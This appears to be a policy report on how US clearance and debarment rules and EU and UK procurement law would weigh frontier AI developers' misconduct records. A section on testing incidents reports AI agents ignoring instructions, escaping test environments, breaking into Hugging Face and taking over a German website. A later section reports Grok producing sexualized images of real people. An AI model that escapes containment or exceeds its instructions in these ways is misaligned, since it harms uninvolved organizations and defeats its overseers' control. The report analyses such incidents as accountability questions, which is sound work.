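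It is less clear what that person should do about it. The manual's standard, whether the company "has demonstrated a commitment to integrity and lawful conduct", seems to leave more room for a reformed company than the regulation's "record" does. The regulation carries more legal weight, but neither text explains how to weigh an open investigation or a settlement without an admission. New guidance may be coming. At a March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, officials reported that a revised manual was about to go out for review and that a handbook on facility clearances was in draft, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

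No public decision or statistic appears to show a company losing or being denied a clearance because of its business integrity. This is only weak evidence that the integrity condition has no effect. Section 117.9 gives a rejected company no hearing and does not require officials to publish their reasons, and a company with a terrible reputation may never find a sponsor. Still, people outside the government have no case that shows how bad a record must be to disqualify a company.

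The published figures cover security practice, so a company could do well on them while paying large penalties for misleading its customers. GAO counted 4,634 security reviews of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2025 and 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year. Most of the violations were reported by the contractors themselves and related to data spills, in which classified information turns up on an unclassified system. There were also 1,032 open vulnerabilities, about 82 percent of which fell into the five largest categories: security procedures, training, decisions about who may see classified information, reporting to the government, and information systems.

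In 2023, DCSA also completed only about a third of the reviews required that year, and it told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. Its officials said that each year of delay left 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities to find. By September 2025, the department had not adopted any of the agency's proposals for more staff, although the number of industrial security personnel grew by about 19 percent that fiscal year. A frontier AI developer probably gets more attention than most companies, because DCSA gives priority to facilities with technologies that foreign adversaries target.

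Officials also seem inclined to look for conditions under which work can go ahead. At the March 2026 meeting, the Defense Department's representative, Jeff Spinnanger, said that security professionals are in the "how business" and that the word "no" does not exist in security policy. He was talking about security in general, so his remark is weak evidence of how officials treat companies with bad records, but it fits a system that usually tries to correct a problem before ending a company's access.

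### Invalidation and revocation

DCSA has two main ways to act against a company that already has a clearance. It can invalidate the clearance, an interim measure that gives the company time to fix a problem, or revoke it.

| | Invalidation | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause | A change at the company, or a breach of the rules, that weakens its protection of secrets | The company can't or won't fix the problem, or has consistently failed to protect secrets |
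| New classified contracts | Stop | Stop |
| Existing classified contracts | Continue if the contracting agency agrees | End, unless the agency decides that finishing the work serves national security better |
| Way back | DCSA restores the clearance once the problem is fixed | A sponsor must make a new request |

When DCSA invalidates a clearance, it must give the company written reasons and a deadline for correcting the problem. Agencies that have contracts with the company then have 15 days to decide whether it may keep working on them. A military unit that depends on a developer's model could therefore keep using it while the clearance is invalid, if the unit's own agency accepted the risk. DCSA does not have to invalidate a clearance immediately after a change at the company if it is satisfied that the classified material is safe.

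Revocation is harder to use against a company whose misconduct has nothing to do with secrets. Section 117.9 allows it when a contractor is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or can't comply with the rulebook's security requirements. A developer that deceived investors but guarded its classified work carefully doesn't obviously fit either description. But the regulation lists no grounds for invalidation, and a company must still satisfy the integrity condition to stay eligible. If DCSA acted on a developer's general business record, it would probably start there.

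Debarment has a more direct effect, because the manual requires DCSA to invalidate the clearance of any company that an agency has placed on the exclusion list. The head of a military department or defense agency may still give the company a new classified contract for a compelling reason, as with unclassified work, but must report that reason to DCSA, along with any extra security measures the company will have to take. DCSA then advises on whether those measures are adequate.

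Agencies must also tell DCSA if they learn anything that reflects badly on the integrity or character of a contractor or its key managers. A purchasing official who is worried about a developer's conduct can therefore send that information to DCSA, even when it would not justify debarment.

### When an executive is the problem

A company's clearance depends on the personal clearances of a few people. The manual requires DCSA to clear the senior management official, usually the chief executive, who has ultimate authority over how the company protects classified information. In a corporation, DCSA must also clear the chair of the board. Other officers and directors need no clearance if they don't need classified information and couldn't harm the company's classified work from their positions. The board passes a resolution naming them and stating that they will not have access to classified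 information and that the company can effectively keep it from them.

Companies routinely use these resolutions, including for foreign directors. The resolutions can let a company keep its clearance when a director has serious debts or a criminal charge, provided that the director has no say over the classified work.

Exclusion is much less useful for someone in a position that requires a clearance. The board can temporarily exclude a new chief executive while the government completes its background check, as long as a cleared employee can take over the security duties. This temporary exclusion isn't available for the security officer or the insider threat official. If the government denies, suspends or revokes the chief executive's clearance, the company must immediately remove that person from the post and cut off all access to classified information. Otherwise the company will lose its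 own clearance or fail to get one.

The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews disputed cases, told the March 2026 meeting that 98 percent of personal clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. Before the government can deny or revoke a clearance, contractors' employees have legal protections that companies do not have under section 117.9.

A developer could also put its government business in a subsidiary with its own cleared managers. The parent would then formally exclude itself from classified information and give the subsidiary full authority to protect that information. A founder who could not get a clearance might then be able to keep running the parent. But DCSA must also vet anyone, including a shareholder, whom it finds to be exercising management authority over the cleared business, so the founder would have to stay out of that business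 in practice.

Larkfield, the fictional developer with four items on its record, shows how the two systems connect. DCSA would find its copyright and consumer settlements in a search of public sources, and an official would have to decide, with little guidance, whether Larkfield still had a record of integrity. The investigation into whether its executives lied to investors could matter more. It might lead the government to suspend the chief executive's personal clearance, and Larkfield would then have to choose between keeping its chief executive and keeping its classified work. If the civilian agency debarred Larkfield for its late report of overbilling, DCSA would have to invalidate the company's clearance, even though the overbilling did not involve classified information.

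### Models that run on someone else's classified network

A trained model is essentially a large file. A cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir, if it has a clearance, can copy the model onto classified servers and run it there, so prompts and answers never leave the network.

Whether the developer then needs its own clearance depends on what its staff can see. The Code of Federal Regulations defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". If a developer hands over its model and can't read the prompts, outputs or usage logs, it appears to have no access and to need no clearance. No security official then has to examine its record of integrity, even if the military relies heavily on its product. The authorization to operate is a separate decision about the system's security.

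The developer will need a clearance if its engineers fix faults on the classified network, train the model further on classified data, or work beside military users where they can't avoid seeing or hearing classified information. At least some of the work that OpenAI's engineers may do at combatant commands very probably requires a clearance.

The structure of a deal can also affect how closely a developer's record is examined, even when the same analysts will use the same model. A main contractor must have a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even if they do all the classified work. A developer that signs a classified contract directly and hires a cloud company to run the model therefore needs a clearance. If the cloud company signs the contract and licenses the model, the developer may not need one.

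Some arrangements fall outside the system. Agencies can give an individual access to secrets under separate authority, so an executive might receive a classified briefing even if their company has no clearance. The Department of the Air Force also exempts contractors from the facility clearance requirement if they are in the Defense Enhanced Security Program, which supports the department's innovation initiative.

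Congress also created a pilot program in the defense authorization act for 2025 that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's infrastructure without building secure facilities of their own. The program removes a large expense but does not change who needs a clearance, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats a company's eligibility for access separately from its ability to store secrets.

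### The EU and UK rules

The European Union's defense procurement directive, 2009/81/EC, lets buyers judge both a company's business record and the security risk it poses. Under Article 39, buyers must exclude a bidder with a final conviction for corruption, fraud, money laundering, terrorism or taking part in a criminal organization, unless an overriding public interest justifies keeping the bidder. They may also exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, such as breaking its duty to protect information under an earlier contract.

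Article 39 also lets an authority reject a company that it finds is not reliable enough to rule out risks to the member state's security. The authority can use any kind of evidence, including protected sources such as intelligence reports. It doesn't need to find past wrongdoing, since under the directive's preamble the risk may come from features of the product or from who owns the company. A defense ministry can therefore act on a credible warning about a developer long before a court has ruled, but the company may have great difficulty answering evidence it isn't allowed to see.

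The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, has mandatory and discretionary grounds for excluding suppliers. The mandatory grounds include bribery, fraud and certain competition offenses. The discretionary grounds include serious breaches of contract, threats to national security, and professional misconduct that raises doubts about a supplier's integrity. An authority does not need a conviction to find professional misconduct, so it could probably consider Larkfield's consumer settlement more easily than an American debarring official could.

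In either category, the authority must also find that the circumstances are continuing or likely to recur, which is close to the American test of present responsibility. Ministers can investigate a supplier and put it on a central debarment list. Authorities must reject bids from a supplier listed on a mandatory ground, but may choose whether to reject those from a supplier listed on a discretionary ground. The Act still allows an authority to award a contract directly to an excluded supplier when there is an overriding public interest, for instance when refusing would harm military operations.

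## What is on the records of the main AI developers

The seven main US developers of frontier AI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Most of the serious items on their records come from privacy, competition and copyright law, as with the fictional Larkfield. Very few involve government contracts.

The table lists the main items and how well established each one is. It leaves out small fines and employment disputes. None of the items is a criminal conviction.

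The last column shows whether a company would have to disclose the item on its certification form or in FAPIIS, the federal contractor database. A debarring official could in theory treat almost any of the items as grounds for debarment under the catch-all clause.

| Company | Item | Status in December 2026 | Would the contracting rules register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search monopoly, 2024 | Court ruling, which Google appealed | No, because it did not concern bids |
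| Google | Advertising technology monopoly, 2025 | Court ruling | No, because it did not concern bids |
| Google | Texas privacy claims, $1.375 billion, 2025 | Settlement without admission | No |
| Microsoft | Bribery case over its Hungarian subsidiary, 2019 | Non-prosecution agreement | No, it is too old and concerned a foreign government |
| Microsoft | Sanctions and export violations, 2023 | Settlement after a self-report | No |
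| Meta | Breach of a privacy order, $5 billion, 2019 | Settlement without admission | No |
| Meta | Scam advertisements in the EU | Open, with a preliminary finding | No |
| Amazon | Prime subscriptions, $2.5 billion, 2025 | Settlement after a partial ruling against Amazon | Probably not |
| Amazon | Federal monopoly suit, 2023 | Allegation | No |
| Anthropic | Pirated books, $1.5 billion, 2025 | Settlement without admission | No |
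| Anthropic | Music publishers' suits | Allegation | No |
| Anthropic | Intrusions into three organizations during testing | Self-reported, with US and EU inquiries | No |
| OpenAI | Intrusion into Hugging Face, and a German website | Self-reported, with US and EU inquiries | No |
| OpenAI | Suits over training data and harm to users | Allegation | No |
| xAI/SpaceX | Sexualized images made by Grok | Open investigations and lawsuits | No, unless charges follow |
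| xAI/SpaceX | EU fine on X, €120 million, 2025 | Regulator's decision | No |
| xAI/SpaceX | Twitter's use of phone numbers, $150 million, 2022 | Settlement without admission | No |

An officer who relied on the forms and the database could therefore see almost none of these records. The officials who vet companies for a facility clearance must also search public sources, so they should see most of them.

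### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

The four older companies have long records partly because they are large and have sold to consumers for decades. A simple count of cases would make them look worse than a young company that has had little time to accumulate them.

Google has lost the most important court cases. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that it had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. A year later he barred such exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed.

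In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had also illegally monopolized two markets for the technology that websites use to sell advertising. The Justice Department, which brought the case, also claimed that federal agencies had overpaid for advertising. Before the trial Google sent it a check for about $2.3 million to cover that claim, without admitting liability.

A company that abuses its position in advertising won't necessarily be careless with military data. But both judges also criticized Google for failing to preserve employees' chat messages that could have been evidence. This failure may matter more to a defense agency than the monopolies do, because the agency has to rely on its supplier to keep honest records and hand them over when something goes wrong.

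Microsoft's most relevant case dates from 2019, when its Hungarian subsidiary paid a criminal penalty of about $8.75 million under a non-prosecution agreement. US prosecutors had investigated a scheme to inflate profit margins on software sold to Hungarian government agencies. Microsoft also settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brought the total to about $25 million. The contracting rules are meant to catch this kind of corruption in public purchasing, but the certification form covers only the past three years, so the case falls outside it.

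In 2023 Microsoft paid more than $3.3 million over apparent violations of sanctions and export controls, which it had reported itself, and $20 million over its handling of children's data on Xbox. In 2024 a federal review board sharply criticized its security practices but made no finding that it had broken the law.

Meta's largest US penalty was for an alleged repeat offense. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused the company, then called Facebook, of breaking a 2012 privacy order, and Meta paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle. In 2024 it paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims over facial recognition. It admitted no wrongdoing in either settlement. The FTC also accused Meta of holding an illegal monopoly in social networking, but Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. Officials who had counted that accusation against Meta before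 the ruling would have been relying on a claim that failed at trial.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, the newest item on Meta's record. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the problem remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports. Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

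Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty, to settle an FTC case about its Prime subscription service. The agency had accused it of enrolling people without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but shortly before the deal the judge had ruled that it broke the law by collecting billing details before disclosing the terms. A separate FTC suit, filed in 2023 with a group of states, accuses Amazon of running an illegal monopoly. The judge set a trial for February 2027.

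### Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest legal matter on Anthropic's record is its settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books could be lawful "fair use", and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought. He rejected that defense for the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in a central library, and sent that part of the case toward trial. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

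Anthropic made the first of two $450 million payments on August 19, 2026, and the second is due no later than September 2027, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investment guide.

Anthropic's settlement is closer to a judgment than Larkfield's private deal was, because a judge must approve a class settlement. Under the broader reading of "civil judgment" in the contracting rules, it might count as one. An official could cite it as a cause for debarment by arguing that knowingly taking pirated books shows a willingness to break rules when convenient. Anthropic could answer that it stopped, paid and destroyed the files.

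Music companies have made similar claims, but no court has made a final ruling on them. In January 2026 a group of publishers, including Universal Music Publishing Group, filed a second suit against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. They could seek more than $3 billion in damages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. Sony Music and Warner Chappell have since sued separately, the market-news service SentiSense reported in *Sony Music and Warner Chappell Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Massive Copyright Infringement*.

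OpenAI faces copyright claims too, including a suit the New York Times filed in 2023. Families have also sued it, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to relatives' suicides. Those allegations are serious, but a lawsuit does not establish that they are true.

The table leaves out Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk because it arose from a dispute over contract terms, not from a past violation of law.

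#### The intrusions during testing

Both companies also have accidents on their records. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

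An earlier case, from May, became public in September. Thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The European Commission was looking into the incident, and a spokesperson said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

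The inquiries into these events are still at an early stage. In the United States, the FTC confirmed on October 15 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe, begun that summer, of possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency is seeking marketing materials, privacy policies and documents about security incidents through subpoenas that each run to more than 50 pages, and it plans to make executives testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting. The subpoenas do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

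When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it told investors about the FTC inquiry, its possible liability for the actions of AI agents and the models that escaped testing, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Companies have to disclose important risks in such filings, so this is not a sign of unusual openness.

The European Commission had sent only requests for information by December 6, although Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research activities, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If the exemption applies, the companies may not have violated the Act, even though nobody disputes that the intrusions happened.

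### Grok, X and SpaceX

SpaceX has taken on the records of xAI and X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In 2022, Twitter paid $150 million because it had collected phone numbers for account security and then used them to target advertising. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission approved X's plan to correct its violations in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

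The most serious item concerns Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok produced images of people, including children, undressed or in sexual poses.

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Senator Warren (2026) cited these figures in a March letter questioning the decision to allow Grok on classified systems. The count may be off by a fair margin because the group extrapolated from a sample and judged people's ages by eye.

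*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, a legal category that a court might not apply to every image. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, The Jerusalem Post reported. His denial and the estimate could both be accurate, because many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear. But the complaint was about sexualized images of children, not only naked ones, so his denial does not address it.

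Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, from a coalition of advocacy groups, refers to reports that Grok made about one nonconsensual sexual deepfake a minute on December 28, or about 1,400 that day. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate of 3 million, which covers all sexualized images over a longer period.

#### The inquiries so far

Authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil, California, France and the EU opened inquiries. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop immediately, and the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued the company over sexual images of her (Law360, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan Cromwell Lead SpaceX XAI Merger*, 2026). French prosecutors are examining possible complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, and Musk ignored a summons there in April.

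The British inquiry is the best documented. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened it on January 12, 2026, to examine whether X had met its duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). During the investigation, Ofcom had learned that unverified accounts could, in certain conditions, see pornography that X was supposed to restrict to adults. X fixed the fault when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set that part aside without making a finding. The rest of the case is open, and the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

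The European Commission had also not decided its Grok case by December 3, so neither of the two regulators that have investigated the images longest had said whether X broke the law.

xAI said in January that it had added measures to block requests for sexualized images of real people, and that it prevents users from generating them where they are illegal, according to Satter, Wang and Dastin. SpaceX's own filings suggest that it expects the scandal to be costly. Its prospectus warned that the investigations could lead the company to lose access to some markets, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

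In August SpaceX reported setting aside $354 million for legal losses it considered "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). It is unclear how much of the money relates to Grok, because SpaceX's legal disputes also include privacy and patent cases (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). Accounting rules require a company to set money aside only when it thinks it will probably lose or settle, though doing so is not an admission.

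### Whether a model's harmful output is the company's misconduct

The Grok case raises the question of when a model's harmful output counts as misconduct by its developer, which rules written for builders and equipment makers did not anticipate. xAI did not choose each image; users asked for them, and a model produced them by a process that nobody fully controls. If every harmful output counted as misconduct, every AI developer would be guilty, because people can trick any current model into producing something it shouldn't. But a rule that covered only deliberate acts by executives would let a company avoid responsibility by not checking what its product does.

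Under British law, the same offensive AI-generated paragraph could be a matter for the regulator on one service and not on another, so the output alone is a poor guide to whether the law applies. When a user shares an AI-generated image on a social network, the law treats it as the user's content, just as if a person had made it, and the network must assess the risk of such content and deal with it. But *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, explains that a chatbot falls outside the law if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

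It makes more sense to judge X by what the company decided than by who was responsible for individual images. Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with EU law, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, even though X had built Grok into its service. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If Vergnolle is right that the law required X to assess Grok, people at the company failed to do so, and a regulator can prove that without deciding who was responsible for any particular image. X could argue that Grok is a separate service, and the European Commission has not yet ruled on whether it is.

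Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them so that it could move quickly. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from press reports and the claims of people suing the company. But if a court confirmed it, it would be much more damaging than the number of images, because it would show that xAI knew about a risk and accepted it.

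It also matters whether a company repeated its misconduct after a warning. The Public Citizen coalition wrote to the White House budget office in August and October 2025, before the image scandal, asking it to suspend federal use of Grok. The coalition says it warned about weak safeguards in those letters. A company that ignores a specific warning is more blameworthy than one that is surprised, but a general complaint about a chatbot's safety is less useful as a warning than a report of the particular fault.

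Agencies can stop using a product without settling any of this. The coalition asked the budget office to suspend Grok's deployment and investigate, citing guidance that tells agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. That test applies to the product, so an agency could decide that Grok fails it without judging xAI's integrity, or that Grok passes while still having doubts about the company.

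### Whether an accident that the company reported should count

OpenAI and Anthropic might reasonably object if officials held the 2026 intrusions against them, because the public knows about the intrusions largely from the companies' own disclosures. If officials punish a company for reporting an accident, other companies will be tempted to keep quiet or test less thoroughly.

Other parts of government already reward disclosure. The Treasury treated Microsoft's sanctions violations more leniently because Microsoft had reported them. Debarring officials and the agency that oversees facility clearances also generally give companies a chance to fix problems they report themselves.

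The intrusions still harmed organizations that had not agreed to take part in any test. Keeping a powerful model inside a secure environment is also close to what a defense agency would be paying for. An agency would be foolish to ignore an accidental failure to do so merely because the company disclosed it.

The contracting rules list a contractor's organization and skills separately from its integrity. An accident is mainly evidence about a developer's controls and skills, while its response to the accident is evidence about its integrity. An officer could therefore conclude that a developer is honest but not yet good enough at containing its models, and ask for better safeguards. Computer crime laws make a similar distinction, since they generally require a person to have intended the unauthorized access.

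Disclosure can also be incomplete. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. That is one regulator's view at the start of an inquiry, and the companies may have had good reasons for leaving things out, such as protecting the organizations their models had attacked. The German website case shows that a company can report an incident to a regulator while the public learns of it only from the press. Officials who want to give credit for openness therefore need to know whom the company told, how soon, and whether it left out anything important.

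OpenAI's agents allegedly took over the German website in May, before the Hugging Face intrusion. If the two incidents had the same cause, and the company knew about the first but did not change how it ran its tests, the second would look more like negligence and less like bad luck. The public record does not yet establish whether that is what happened.

### Whether breaking a voluntary safety promise counts

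AI developers have made many promises that no law required. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all seven companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models before the next summit, in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. It said it would finish the framework within three months but did not publish it until August 2025.

Anthropic promised in a 2023 policy not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that a pause would do little good if its competitors carried on.

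A contracting officer would not find either episode on any form, and neither company broke a contract with the government. But breaking a promise to customers can be illegal if they relied on it. Twitter paid its 2022 penalty partly because it told users it wanted their phone numbers for security, then also used them to target ads. The FTC's request for marketing materials from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that the agency may be comparing what the companies told customers about safety with what they did.

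The strongest argument for ignoring broken promises that had no legal force is that counting them would penalize companies that make promises while sparing those that make none. If officials treated each change of policy as misconduct, lawyers would advise companies to make their commitments vague or stop making them, and the public would lose a useful source of pressure.

The opposing argument is that agencies depend on commitments they can't easily check. If a developer says it tests each new model for dangerous abilities, the agency often has to take its word for it. A history of quietly abandoning such commitments is a reason for doubt, even if they weren't legally binding.

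How the company changed course probably matters most. Anthropic announced its new policy and gave reasons, so people who had relied on the old one could object or look elsewhere. The change wasn't dishonest, as secretly ignoring a promise still on its website would have been. An open change can still be a bad one, and officials may reasonably give less weight to Anthropic's next commitment because it dropped an earlier one.

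xAI's promise about images is harder to judge. In June 2026, months after the company had said that it was blocking such requests, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated images still on the Grok platform. If users had made them after January, the new measures had failed. If they were older images that xAI hadn't removed, the company had arguably kept the narrow promise it made and left much of the harm in place. In either case, an official would want to ask xAI what it had done to check that its safeguards worked.

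Agencies can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the promises they care about into the contract. Breaking one would then be a failure to perform, which contracting staff can record and a debarring official can act on if it is serious enough.

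## The case for barring companies with serious records

Some people would bar a company with a serious record of misconduct from national security work, however good its product is. Among AI developers, xAI has drawn this argument most often. Since August 2025, critics of its chatbot, Grok, have made their case in letters, essays and press statements. Most have asked for something narrower than a bar on xAI, but their combined reasons make the fullest case for one.

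### What the critics asked for

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, organized three letters to the White House budget office, which writes the rules on how agencies use AI. More than 30 groups signed the first, *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok*, on August 28, 2025. They asked the office to prohibit Grok throughout the federal government. Their reasons included answers in which Grok claimed there was a "white genocide" in South Africa, questioned the Holocaust's death toll and called itself "MechaHitler". They argued that these answers violated President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

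The General Services Administration (GSA) still made Grok available to every agency in September, at 42 cents per agency, until March 2027. The coalition then narrowed its request in Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), sent in October, asking the budget office to suspend Grok under that deal until officials had determined whether it met the government's own AI rules. After the image scandal, the coalition also demanded a formal investigation of Grok's failures and of how officials had approved it, in Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026).

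J.B. Branch, who works on technology companies for Public Citizen, makes the legal argument in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*. He relies on the same budget office guidance as the coalition. He argues that approval under that guidance is provisional, so agencies must reconsider it when new evidence appears. The new evidence was that users could easily get Grok to make sexualized pictures of apparent minors, and that several governments had opened investigations. He concludes that agencies must stop using Grok until they have completed a full review.

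This argument works well against using Grok as office software, but it is weaker for national security work because the main memo, M-25-21, does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. To keep Grok off a classified network, officials would have to find another rule or choose to apply the memo's standard anyway.

Members of Congress have mostly asked questions about the Pentagon's dealings with xAI. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether officials had discussed the company's $200 million award with Elon Musk while he worked for the government (Senator Warren's office, 2025, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*). In February 2026, six senators asked whether the Department of Defense had reviewed Grok's past incidents before announcing that it would use the chatbot. They also asked whether X or SpaceX would be able to see the military's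 prompts and Grok's answers, in a letter posted by Senator Ossoff's office (2026). In March, Warren asked for the classified-network agreement, the department's messages with Musk and any test results.

None of these requests would have barred xAI as a company. Branch's "suspension" would stop agencies from using one product while they reviewed it, whereas suspension under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) stops them from giving the company new contracts. The difference grew when SpaceX bought xAI, because a bar on the company could now also affect SpaceX's rockets and satellites.

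The critics' grounds are also a mixture. Some concern what the model does and others what the company did.

| Ground | What it concerns | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic and conspiratorial answers | The model | Posted in public; Musk conceded that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" |
| Vulnerability to corrupted training data | The model | Unnamed people who reviewed Grok for the government |
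| Sexualized images | The model's output and xAI's choice of safeguards | Widely documented, but regulators had not ruled on whether X broke the law |
| Lack of published safety tests | The company's conduct | The coalition's complaint |
| Private chats that appeared in Google searches | The company's handling of data | Press reports |
| Operating gas turbines without air permits | The company's record | Allegation in a pending lawsuit |

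The image investigations and the turbine lawsuit most clearly belong on an integrity record, but neither appears to have led to a finding against xAI. An official who fully agreed with the letters could therefore conclude that Grok was unfit for use but that misconduct by the company had not been proven.

### Warnings from inside the government

The critics gained support on February 27, 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that officials at several agencies had raised concerns about xAI's tools. The warnings came before the department agreed that week to allow Grok in classified settings, according to Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

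According to a report largely reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), the National Security Agency conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Anthropic's Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Defense Department from using Grok. During the Biden administration, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office also declined to pursue Grok. Its staff had trouble tracing the data used to train the model, and thought xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses by attacking its own system.

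More warnings followed under President Trump. A GSA team reported that Grok's safety failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The Defense Department's responsible-AI team sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety and whether it met government ethics standards. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter.

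These accounts come largely from unnamed people, and the agencies' reviews are not public. The National Security Agency's findings are also old for AI, since xAI released several versions of Grok after November 2024. Government reviewers also disagreed. GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and found that it met the agency's guidelines, an official told FedScoop in 2025. The two GSA assessments may be compatible, because a model can behave acceptably with filters but be unsafe without them. The Journal also reported that officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

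The security review's age supports the critics' case in one way. A new version can fix a model's faults within months, so test results soon go out of date. But if xAI habitually did too little testing of its own, that would matter for every later version too. This is the best reason to judge the company as well as the product, even though most of the evidence is about the product.

The department went ahead, and its spokesman, Sean Parnell, told the Journal that it was excited to work with xAI, "one of America's national champion frontier AI companies". Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA official in charge of the 42-cent deal, said that his agency had followed its procedures and would keep offering Grok. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that, by September, the department was giving Grok and ChatGPT to 3 million military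 and civilian workers.

The department does not appear to have answered the senators in public. When reporters asked about Warren's first letter, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that "the department responds directly to the author" of letters from Congress. It may have replied privately. But Warren (2026) complained in July that, despite earlier requests, the department had given no details of its classified AI contracts beyond the fact that they allowed all "lawful operational use". Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether officials found xAI's record acceptable or never examined it.

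### Depending on the company's word

Secrecy is the reason for exclusion that applies most directly to national security work. The public learned about Grok's images because users posted them on X, where journalists could find them and researchers could count them. On a classified network, few people see the model's answers, and describing them to a reporter may be a crime. Without most of the outside scrutiny that exposes careless companies, the government depends more on what the company tells it.

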